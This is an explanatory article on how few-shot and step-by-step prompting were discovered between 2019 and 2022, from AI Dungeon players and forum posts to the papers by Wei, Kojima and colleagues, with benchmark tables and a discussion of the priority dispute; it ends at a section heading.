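# Prompting techniques found by trial and error, and what they show about language models

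## What a prompt does to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text that the model receives and then continues or answers. A prompting technique is a way of writing prompts meant to get better results from the same model. The two best-known techniques are putting a few solved examples before the question and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Users and researchers found them between 2019 and 2022, mostly by trial and error on existing models, and most of the explanations came later.

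*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 58 techniques for text alone and found that researchers still use the field's basic terms in conflicting ways. Even the meaning of "prompt" has changed. In one early example, a request to translate the word "llama" into French, only "llama" counted as the prompt and the rest was a "task description". As used here, the word covers everything the model receives. In a chat product that usually includes standing instructions from the company (a system prompt) and the earlier conversation, so the line a user types may be a small part of the prompt.

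### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This computation depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. After training, an ordinary prompt does not change the weights.

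To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes two ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and a value of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

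If x stands for the prompt and y for an output made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The prompt appears after the bar in every factor, so changing the prompt can change every token of the answer. The tokens the model has already written also appear there, which will matter for step-by-step reasoning.

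A language model's weights fix a function, and the prompt is the input to that function. The same weights can therefore give a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another that asks for the same thing. Inside the network, an operation called attention uses the weights and the prompt's tokens to compute how much each position in the text should draw on each earlier position. Xiao and Zhu give the example of the sentence "John seems happy today." On its own, it might well lead to another sentence about John. If it is followed by a line asking whether the sentence is grammatically correct, and then the word "Answer:", "Yes" becomes a likely next token.

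A prompt can only draw on what training has put into the weights. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model trained without any Inuktitut, which will probably translate the language badly however the request is worded. The remedy is more training data.

### One question, three prompts

Suppose a café sells 23 muffins at 3 pounds each and 17 coffees at 2 pounds each. How much money does it take in? The muffins bring in 69 pounds and the coffees 34, for a total of 103 pounds. The three prompts below all contain this question, and their continuations are invented for illustration.

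The simplest prompt states the question and ends with "Answer:". This is zero-shot prompting, which means asking for a task without giving any solved example. A number usually follows such a line, so the first token or two must give the total. Whether the model continues with "103" or "93", it has had no room to write down 69 or 34 first.

Another prompt uses few-shot prompting, which here means putting two solved examples before the same question. In the first, a stall sells 4 pies at 5 pounds each and 6 teas at 1 pound each, and the answer is 26. In the second, a kiosk sells 12 apples at 2 pounds each and 10 juices at 3 pounds each, and the answer is 54. The café question follows, again ending with "Answer:". The examples show, without any instruction, that the task is to add two products and that the answer should be a bare number. This makes "103" alone a more likely continuation, though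 the model still has to give the total without working through any steps first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in. It also describes zero-shot prompting as sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form of answer is wanted until they have seen an example.

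In-context learning is improvement at a task that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learning" misleading, because the examples may only specify which task the user has in mind. Schulhoff and colleagues' reading seems natural for the muffin problem, since two sums about pies and apples could hardly teach a model to multiply.

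The remaining prompt gives no examples, but asks the model to work through the problem step by step before stating the total. A likely continuation is now: "The muffins bring in 23 × 3 = 69 pounds. The coffees bring in 17 × 2 = 34 pounds. Together that is 69 + 34 = 103 pounds." The intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such steps by few-shot prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, writing out the working in every solved example. Asking for steps without giving examples is the zero-shot version.

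By the time the model reaches the final number, the tokens "69" and "34" come after the bar in the formula, along with the prompt, and only one addition remains. But if the model writes 23 × 3 = 66, then 66 comes after the bar instead, and the likely total is 100. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that when the models of that time went off course in a solution, it soon became unrecoverable. Newer models often go back and correct an earlier step.

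The written steps may be a record of how the model got its answer, but this needs separate evidence. The degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer is called its faithfulness. As early as 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote only that the chain suggests how the model "might have arrived" at the answer.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The same prompt can have different effects on models with different training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text, so it continues the prompt as a document. If the prompt looks like a page from an exam, the model may write another question instead of an answer. Much of early prompting involved writing the start of a document whose natural continuation was the desired output.

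An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to make each response more probable given its instruction. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if they are high quality, whereas the original training may take billions or trillions of tokens. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) links this last stage in particular with better zero-shot performance, which makes sense because a zero-shot prompt is often just an instruction.

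A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. A base model in 2022 might write out steps only if the prompt asked for them, whereas a reasoning model does so without being asked. A result about asking for steps therefore means little without the model's name and date.

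Outsiders cannot always tell how a model was trained. Wei and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's service, and wrote that these "presumably" corresponded to instruction-tuned models of certain sizes.

### How to measure the effect of a prompt

One correct answer to the muffin question would be weak evidence for any technique, because the model might have got it right without it. Researchers instead test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and measure its accuracy, the share it gets right.

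GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, is a benchmark that comes up constantly in this field. It consists of 8,500 school-level word problems in English, written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen in a week and 16 people share them equally (the answer is 6). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. As intended, the problems were hard for the largest models of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of the problems contain errors serious enough to spoil them.

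Only the final answer counts towards the score, so a program has to find it in the model's text and recognise that "103", "£103" and "one hundred and three pounds" are all correct. A technique can therefore seem to help or hurt merely because it changes the form of the answer. In a case study by Schulhoff and colleagues, in which a model had to label online posts, the program could not read a label from about 11 per cent of the outputs. Writing out "Question" in place of "Q", with similar changes for the reasoning and the answer, raised the share to about 16 per cent.

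A technique's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the accuracy of the same model on the same questions with an ordinary prompt. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, when the prompt contained only an instruction. It answered 68.0 per cent with one solved example and 71.2 per cent with many. The weights were the same throughout, so the prompt caused the difference of nearly seven points. Wei and colleagues used ordinary few-shot prompting as their baseline, then added written steps to the examples. They reported that they had not tuned these examples, which matters because an experimenter who tries fifty versions of a favourite technique and one version of the baseline will tend to find that the technique does better.

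Chance also affects measured accuracy. Suppose a model that samples its answers reaches the correct answer, 103, in seven attempts out of ten. A single attempt would be marked either right or wrong, so it is better to sample repeatedly. The score then depends on how the attempts are counted. The model's average accuracy on this question is 0.7, but it gets full marks if only its most common answer is scored. It also gets full marks if one success is enough, as in a measure used by Cobbe and colleagues, who counted the problems solved at least once in 100 guesses. Prompts can be compared only if they are scored the same way. The choice of questions adds more noise. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between two prompts may be luck.

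Strictly, a measured difference in performance applies only to the exact wording that produced it. Xiao and Zhu warn that a small modification to a prompt can greatly change the output. Prompt sensitivity is the term for results that change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. To find out which part of a prompt is responsible for its effect, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes or corrupts one part and measures how much performance drops. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, through prompting, tools or further training.

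### What "found by trial and error" means

Schulhoff and colleagues published their prompt engineer's working log, which shows trial and error at its most basic. The task was to detect posts whose writers said they felt trapped, a sign of suicide risk. The engineer pasted an email above the definition of this feeling, accidentally including it twice. Removing the duplicate made the results worse, and removing the email entirely made performance collapse. Adding a third copy did not help. The log contains no explanation for these effects. Nobody would have predicted them, but they come from one person's work on one task and are no reason to paste emails into prompts.

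The famous techniques had precedents or reasonable hunches behind them. Wei and colleagues knew of earlier work that trained models to write out their steps. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of problems when trained to write full solutions, and 5.2 per cent when trained to give the answer alone. Brown and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve as models grew. But nobody had started from next-token prediction and worked out that a few solved examples or a written chain of steps would raise accuracy, by how much, and in which models. "Found by trial and error" here means only that someone saw the effect before anyone had derived it, and the explanation followed.

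Holtzman and Tan (2025) put the point more strongly in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They write that such discoveries "were rarely the result of theoretical foresight", and describe in-context learning as a side effect of larger models that nobody had predicted. Their position paper defends prompting, and it goes too far on in-context learning, given the hypothesis that Brown and colleagues tested. But they seem to be right that such discoveries were rarely derived from theory. They also usefully distinguish exploratory prompting, which tries new prompts to find unpredicted behaviour, from a prompting study, which varies prompts in a planned way to test a stated hypothesis. The engineer with his email was exploring. For a study, he would have had to predict what a second copy would do, and then test the prediction on posts he had not yet used.

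## How users and researchers found the techniques, 2019 to 2022

### "TL;DR:" and the first solved examples

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether a model that had only learned to predict text from the web could do tasks nobody had trained it for. To get summaries, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles and let GPT-2 continue. People on internet forums often put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a long post, so a summary is a likely continuation.

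GPT-2's summaries were poor. They focused on the later parts of the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Radford and colleagues scored the summaries by their overlap in words and phrases with human-written ones, and GPT-2 barely did better than three random sentences from the article. But the score fell by 6.4 points when they left "TL;DR:" out of the prompt. This ablation gave the cue stronger evidence than most prompting discoveries of the next two years had at first.

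The GPT-2 paper also used solved examples. For translation, the prompt contained pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2's French translations were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary. Few-shot prompting existed before GPT-3, but it did not yet work well.

Brown and colleagues made few-shot prompting the main subject of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and tested it on dozens of benchmarks with eight models of different sizes. In the arithmetic tests, GPT-3 saw solved examples in the prompt and had to give its answer straight away, without writing out intermediate steps. It got all the two-digit additions right, about 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications, but only 21 per cent of expressions with three single-digit numbers, such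 as 6 + (4 × 8).

### AI Dungeon, July 2020

Players of a text adventure soon found a way round this weakness. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, had launched AI Dungeon in December 2019, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. A player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The first version ran on GPT-2. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, its newer model, and paying players could then use it by choosing a setting called Dragon. Other people reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send prompts to the company's servers and get text back.

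In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern (2021) dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to these players and API users. In his account, GPT-3 failed at problems such as multiplication when people asked only for the answer, but could solve them if the player set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. The GPT-3 paper supports him on multiplication, but his claim that the model failed at most simple arithmetic is too strong, given its perfect score on two-digit addition.

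Gwern lists the records in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on his website. The earliest entries from 2020 are anonymous threads on the message board 4chan. In one, players talk to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a series of Japanese novels. In another, Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, does arithmetic. Two posts by a user called kleptid have an exact date, 17 July 2020.

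A character probably helps in the same way as the request for steps in the muffin problem. If a player asks a shopkeeper in the story for 17 × 12, she will probably reply with just a number, but if the player asks her to explain her working to an apprentice, the story will probably continue with her doing the calculation aloud, one step at a time. That may also be why players found the effect before benchmark researchers did. People talking to a character naturally ask her to explain herself, whereas a benchmark prompt usually asks for a short answer that a program can mark.

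Several other people reported similar findings that year. A user called blixt found it helpful to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in brackets. Brockman worked on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had scored 49 per cent on it with GPT-3, no better than chance. The title of Brockman's entry in Gwern's directory mentions a clarification step and a score of 69 per cent. That score comes from the development questions, which people use to tune their prompts, so it may overstate the method's benefit.

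Gwern had been trying prompts on GPT-3 since June 2020, mostly for poetry and parody. He found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved a great deal when he wrote long numbers with commas, and attributed this to how the software splits digits into tokens. On his page about GPT-3, he also highlighted the players' discovery as something GPT-2 could not do. By 2021 Latitude was using intermediate text in its own tools. Its *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) describes bots that evaluate a piece of writing by producing an intermediate step and then a score. The bots accidentally acquired distinct personalities while Latitude was optimising them.

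### Zachary Robertson's list of numbers

Most of these reports are short. Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the prompts, the outputs and many of the mistakes, so readers can see how much of the work the person did and how much the model did.

Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively. A recursive procedure for this takes the first number off the list, adds it to a running total, and repeats this on the rest until the list is empty. When Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to do it, the answer was muddled, and a follow-up answer proposed taking an item from an empty list. He asked how that was possible, and the reply was that it isn't and the program would crash. GPT-3 then produced a new algorithm with a running total, which Robertson called good, although one line adds the total to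 itself. Its later suggestions were to split the list into halves, then thirds. Robertson rejected both, steered the conversation towards taking one item at a time, and eventually stated the procedure himself.

Robertson then tried to get GPT-3 to carry it out. Given the list 7, 4, 9, it correctly gave 7 as the first digit and 4, 9 as the rest. On the next list, GPT-3 output a complaint about having to implement everything, then wrote Robertson's next question and answered it. He found that two separate sessions worked better, one to take the list apart and one to keep the total.

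GPT-3 had more trouble with addition. It answered 5 for 0 + 4, then corrected this after Robertson pointed out the error. It once answered 483 for 455 + 38 (the sum is 493) and added, "I remembered to carry this time!" After more coaching, the session included correct sums for 278 + 56 and 245 + 76. Then, for 115 + 23, GPT-3 carried a 1 when there was nothing to carry and answered 1241. Robertson commented that it had almost learned to carry and then "over-fit", meaning that it had applied the lesson too widely.

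The complete run used the list 9, 3, 4, 5 and gave the correct running totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21. Robertson had twice asked for a new output because the first one contained no answer.

Robertson, not GPT-3, chose the procedure, divided it between two sessions and carried the results from one to the other by hand. One reader commented that the most popular demonstrations would be those that best hid the human's share of the work, though he thought there was only a little of that here. That seems too generous for the first half of the post, where Robertson's questions ruled out one wrong idea after another. The method looks more like the one Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) studied in *AI Chains*, where the output of one prompt becomes part of the next, than like a chain of thought, in which the model writes all the steps itself.

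Robertson was "reasonably confident" that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce his results. Two readers had trouble. One pasted in the opening question on the Dragon setting and got a different, less useful reply. He had also failed to reproduce other published GPT-3 feats, and said that after he asked for one translation into French, GPT-3 translated later prompts at random. The other reader suspected that AI Dungeon used a weaker version of GPT-3 than the API. Robertson answered that they would probably not get his exact results without copying his sessions, and that the first reader had given up too early, because a user can respond to a bad answer and teach the model. He also admitted that finding the right prompts had been hard and that he had nearly quit several times.

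### From posts to papers, 2021 and 2022

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which recorded some of this informal knowledge. They revisited the translation tests in the GPT-3 paper and found that a prompt with the labels "French:" and "English:" but no solved examples could match or beat prompts with them. They concluded that examples often work by pointing the model to a task it has already learned. They also suggested ways to make GPT-3 write out its reasoning, including the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," but did not measure how well that sentence worked.

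Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (November 2021), in *Show Your Work*, called the written steps a scratchpad. For long addition, the scratchpad held the digits and carries that a pupil would write down. In most of their experiments they trained models on such worked solutions, but in one they only put examples in the prompt. The task was to evaluate polynomials, such as 2x² + 3x − 1 when x is 4. A large model answered about 9 per cent correctly when the examples contained only answers, and about 20 per cent when they also contained the steps. This was few-shot prompting with a chain of thought, two months before the paper that made the method famous.

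"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" appeared in January 2022. Wei and colleagues wrote examples with the reasoning steps in ordinary sentences and tested them on several families of models, using common-sense questions as well as mathematics. On GSM8K, these examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 18 to 57 per cent. The method probably became well known more because of the size of this gain and the range of tasks than because the idea was new.

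In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues published *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, which used no examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then sent the whole text back with a second cue asking for the final answer. With one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 18 to 79 per cent. They compared 16 phrases on that set, including "Abrakadabra!" and the sentence from Reynolds and McDonell, which had not been scored before.

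### Whether theory played a part

Gwern writes that step-by-step prompting "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release". This looks right for the players of July 2020, but it is incomplete as an account of the whole history, because many of the people involved had a reason for what they tried.

Radford and colleagues had a reason to expect something like "TL;DR:" to work. Text on the web contains many tasks together with their solutions, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning, or a long post followed by a summary. A model that gets good enough at predicting such text should therefore learn to do the tasks. They could not tell from this argument how large a model they would need, and their own summaries were not very good. But they were looking for the behaviour when they found it, as were Brown and colleagues, who had a hypothesis about in-context learning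 and model size.

The idea that a model does better at mathematics if it writes out the working was in print by 2017, three years before the Holo conversations in AI Dungeon. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected 100,000 algebra questions, each with five options and a written explanation of the answer. They argued that a network would struggle to learn to go straight from a question to its answer, and that the explanations would break the task into smaller steps. The network they trained to write explanations chose the right option about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was not prompted in the modern sense, because it had to learn its one task from scratch.

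Nye and colleagues also argued that intermediate tokens let a model do more computation before it answers. A model of this kind passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If the answer has to come first, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Each intermediate token adds another pass through the layers, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. Reynolds and McDonell had made much the same point in February 2021, when they warned against questions that force the verdict into the first token. Anyone who knew how these models were built could have worked this out before GPT-3 existed, but apparently nobody both worked it out and tried it as a prompt before the players found the technique.

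Robertson was trying out a known scheme on a new model rather than simply playing with it. He called his idea unoriginal, and its terms "factoring" and "amplification" come from earlier AI safety proposals, in which several copies of a model each answer a small part of a question too hard for one copy. His slides from the same year, *GPT3: Imitation Learning that Imitates Learning*, also introduce GPT-3 through the mathematics of next-word prediction before describing what it can do.

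Wei and colleagues combined two lines of research they knew well, training on written explanations and few-shot prompting. Once both existed, combining them was a natural experiment. Kojima and colleagues knew this work too, but they could not have predicted from it which of their 16 phrases would do best. Trial and error mattered most in finding the exact wording. It also led players to discover that an existing model would write useful steps with no further training. Theory contributed more to the broader idea that written steps help.

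### The dispute over priority

In April 2026 Alex Reisner published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" in *The Atlantic*. He summarises the article as saying that the AI industry "is just copying a trick that was invented by gamers on 4chan in 2020". Gwern had made a milder version of the claim for years. He writes that others repeatedly "rediscovered" the method, first EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available models, and then several academic groups under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought". Gwern is a party to the dispute, since he publicised the discovery in 2020 and maintains the list that supplies much of the evidence. But the dates on that list come from public posts, and they put the players well ahead of Nye and Wei.

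Some retellings are less accurate. Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did* dates Robertson's post to mid-2021, a year too late. It also says that anyone with an AI Dungeon subscription could reproduce the trick, but the readers who commented on Robertson's post had a different experience.

Who was first depends on what counts as the discovery. Ling and colleagues have the better claim to finding that models solve more problems when they write out the working, though others may have preceded them. The players of July 2020 seem to have been the first to get such working from a large general-purpose model by prompting alone, which is the part Reisner and Gwern care about. Based on dates alone, I would credit the players with that part without much hesitation.

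"Copying" is a stronger charge, and the posts' earlier dates do not prove it. Wei and colleagues credited a line of academic work from Ling's explanations to Cobbe and Nye, which would have been enough to suggest their experiment without 4chan. Reisner's "just" also leaves out the training that developers had to do to produce today's reasoning models, which no AI Dungeon player did. It is fair to complain that researchers ignored public posts from 2020 that bore directly on their subject. But the 2022 papers were useful because they compared results with and without the written steps on hundreds of questions, which those posts did not do.

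### What a case report can establish

The screenshots and posts of 2020 are like medical case reports, each of which describes a single patient with an unusual illness or recovery. A genuine screenshot shows that a model produced a certain output at least once. Sometimes that is enough to disprove a claim, such as the claim that GPT-3 could never work through a multiplication in steps, provided that the example is too long and specific to be a lucky guess.

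A case report gives little idea of how often the behaviour occurs. AI Dungeon let players discard an output and ask for another, which they called re-rolling. If GPT-3 solves a problem in one attempt out of five, a player who tries five times will see at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A screenshot of that solution will look the same as one from a model that is always right. Robertson disclosed his two re-rolls, which makes his post more useful than most. One of his readers recommended starting with about four examples, asking a new question, re-rolling until the answer is good, and repeating this about three times. By then the prompt also contains three answers the user picked, so success on the next question can't be credited to the original wording.

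Selection also happens between users. If a thousand players try to get a wolf-goddess character to do arithmetic and ten succeed, the ten will post about it. Gwern's directory lists things people thought worth keeping, and no similar list exists of failed attempts.

A case report also provides little evidence about other tasks. Robertson's coaching helped with carrying in two sums and then seems to have hurt performance on a third. One success at multiplication could not have shown whether written steps would also help with translation or questions about history.

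Perhaps the most serious gap in Robertson's post is the lack of a baseline, since it gives no result for simply asking GPT-3 to add 9, 3, 4 and 5. The GPT-3 paper offers a rough substitute. It reports that GPT-3 did badly on expressions with three single-digit numbers and nearly perfectly on sums of two small numbers, so splitting a longer sum into a series of short ones plausibly did help. But the paper's expressions mixed addition with other operations, its prompts contained solved examples, and Latitude's version of the model may have differed from OpenAI's. For 455 + 38, the coaching may even have hurt, because Robertson's session got the sum wrong, while GPT-3 with ordinary solved examples answered about four in five three-digit additions correctly.

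## Benchmark tests of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, 2022 to 2026

### Eight hand-written examples

The AI Dungeon posts showed that GPT-3 could write useful steps, but not how much the steps helped. Wei and colleagues measured this in 2022 by giving the same models the same questions with two kinds of few-shot prompt. For mathematics, both prompts contained the same eight word problems, which the researchers had composed by hand, with solutions. In one problem, a grove has 15 trees, workers plant some more, and then there are 21. The question is how many they planted. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 6, while the chain-of-thought prompt first included the reasoning that there were 15 trees originally and 21 afterwards, so the workers must have planted 21 − 15 = 6.

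These eight examples were used for four benchmarks, including GSM8K. The fifth, AQuA, is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions by Ling and colleagues, so its four examples, with solutions, came from its own training set. The models tested were LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex (a model for writing computer code) from OpenAI, all with greedy decoding.

The first version of the paper covered only LaMDA, which made a modest gain on GSM8K, from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues added the other models in later versions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

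| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
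| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Wei and colleagues report no results for the original 2020 GPT-3, so their figures are weak evidence of what players that year could have expected.

Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out steps. Their steps were fluent but illogical, and often didn't lead to an answer that a program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought brings gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Their table suggests a lower and less regular threshold, since chain of thought tripled the accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model.

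"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) analysed 45 mistakes by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what larger models did better. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 cases and left out a step in 18, and the other 7 mistakes were of various kinds. One question asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Arithmetic slips had a fairly small effect on the largest PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, which rose by less than two points, to 58.6 per cent, when a program redid the sums in its solutions.

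The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 per cent with either prompt, and the largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent. On MultiArith, a set of 600 school problems that need several steps, PaLM rose from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent and GPT-3 from 33.8 to 91.7.

Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results outside mathematics from the beginning. It raised PaLM's accuracy at judging whether sentences about sport are plausible from 80.5 to 95.4 per cent, above the 84 per cent scored by an unaided sports enthusiast. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points, and GPT-3 dropped from 79.5 to 73.5 per cent.

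Writing good examples still took trial and error after the method had a name. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items by writing out steps. Two of them tried and failed to write examples that worked, but a third wrote examples with which the model solved the task perfectly.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues replaced the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". They then used a second cue to get the final answer, which for arithmetic was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" would count as 375. The zero-shot baseline used only the answer cue.

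Unlike Wei and colleagues, they tested the original GPT-3 as well as its instruction-tuned successors. The two successors in the table, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, are the largest they tested. The figures are percentages of MultiArith problems solved.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
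| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The well-known 61-point gain was for text-davinci-002. The same sentence improved the original GPT-3's score by only about 16 points, and the model still got about four out of five problems wrong. Examples with worked steps helped it much more, presumably because a base model continues a visible pattern more reliably than it follows a request. Instruction tuning probably explains part of the difference between the models, but the table can't show how much. The two later versions also differed in their training data, and Kojima and colleagues note that OpenAI had published little about that data.

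In other models, as Wei and colleagues had found, the larger ones benefited more. On GSM8K, the sentence raised the largest PaLM's score from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent, but the 8-billion-parameter version's only from 2.1 to 2.4. On MultiArith, GPT-2 and the 13-billion-parameter open model OPT both did slightly worse with the sentence than without it. When Kojima and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question from the largest PaLM and took the most common answer, its GSM8K score rose further, from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent.

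Some of the gains outside arithmetic came from the answer cue. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. With one cue, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7 per cent without step-by-step reasoning and 54.8 per cent with it. Guessing should give about 50 per cent, so the score of 12.7 suggests that the replies were often in the wrong form. When Kojima and colleagues used the plainer cue "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 per cent without the steps and 52.3 per cent with them. On MultiArith, changing the cue made little difference, so the gain from step-by-step reasoning looks real there.

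Their comparison of 16 phrases also used MultiArith and text-davinci-002. They sorted the phrases into those that encouraged reasoning, those that discouraged or misdirected it, and those unrelated to it.

| Phrase placed at the start of the answer | Group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encouraging | 78.7 |
| First, | encouraging | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | encouraging | 74.5 |
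| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | encouraging | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | encouraging | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encouraging | 70.3 |
| Let's think | encouraging | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | encouraging | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | encouraging | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
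| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| No phrase | baseline | 17.7 |

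With 600 questions, a score near 79 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The winning phrase's lead over the single word "First," is therefore too small to mean much, but its lead over "Let's think" is large enough to be meaningful. The winning score of 78.7 may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the same questions used to pick the winner.

Every phrase that invited reasoning beat the baseline by at least 28 points, while none of the others beat it by more than about one. So extra words alone did not help this model. The table does not establish why steps help, because a phrase that produces steps also makes the output longer and changes its form. The low score for one of the misleading phrases is hard to interpret, because the phrase was a request for an incorrect answer and the model may have complied.

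Step-by-step reasoning could also make answers worse. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the model's accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. One question was about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included "child's room" and "house". The model correctly chose the child's room without steps, but with steps it wrote that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore the house. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right number and then did another calculation that made the answer wrong. One problem was to find what a restaurant charges a group of 15 when adults pay 5 dollars and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly worked out 35 dollars for the seven adults, then added the 8 children and answered 43.

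### Which tasks benefit

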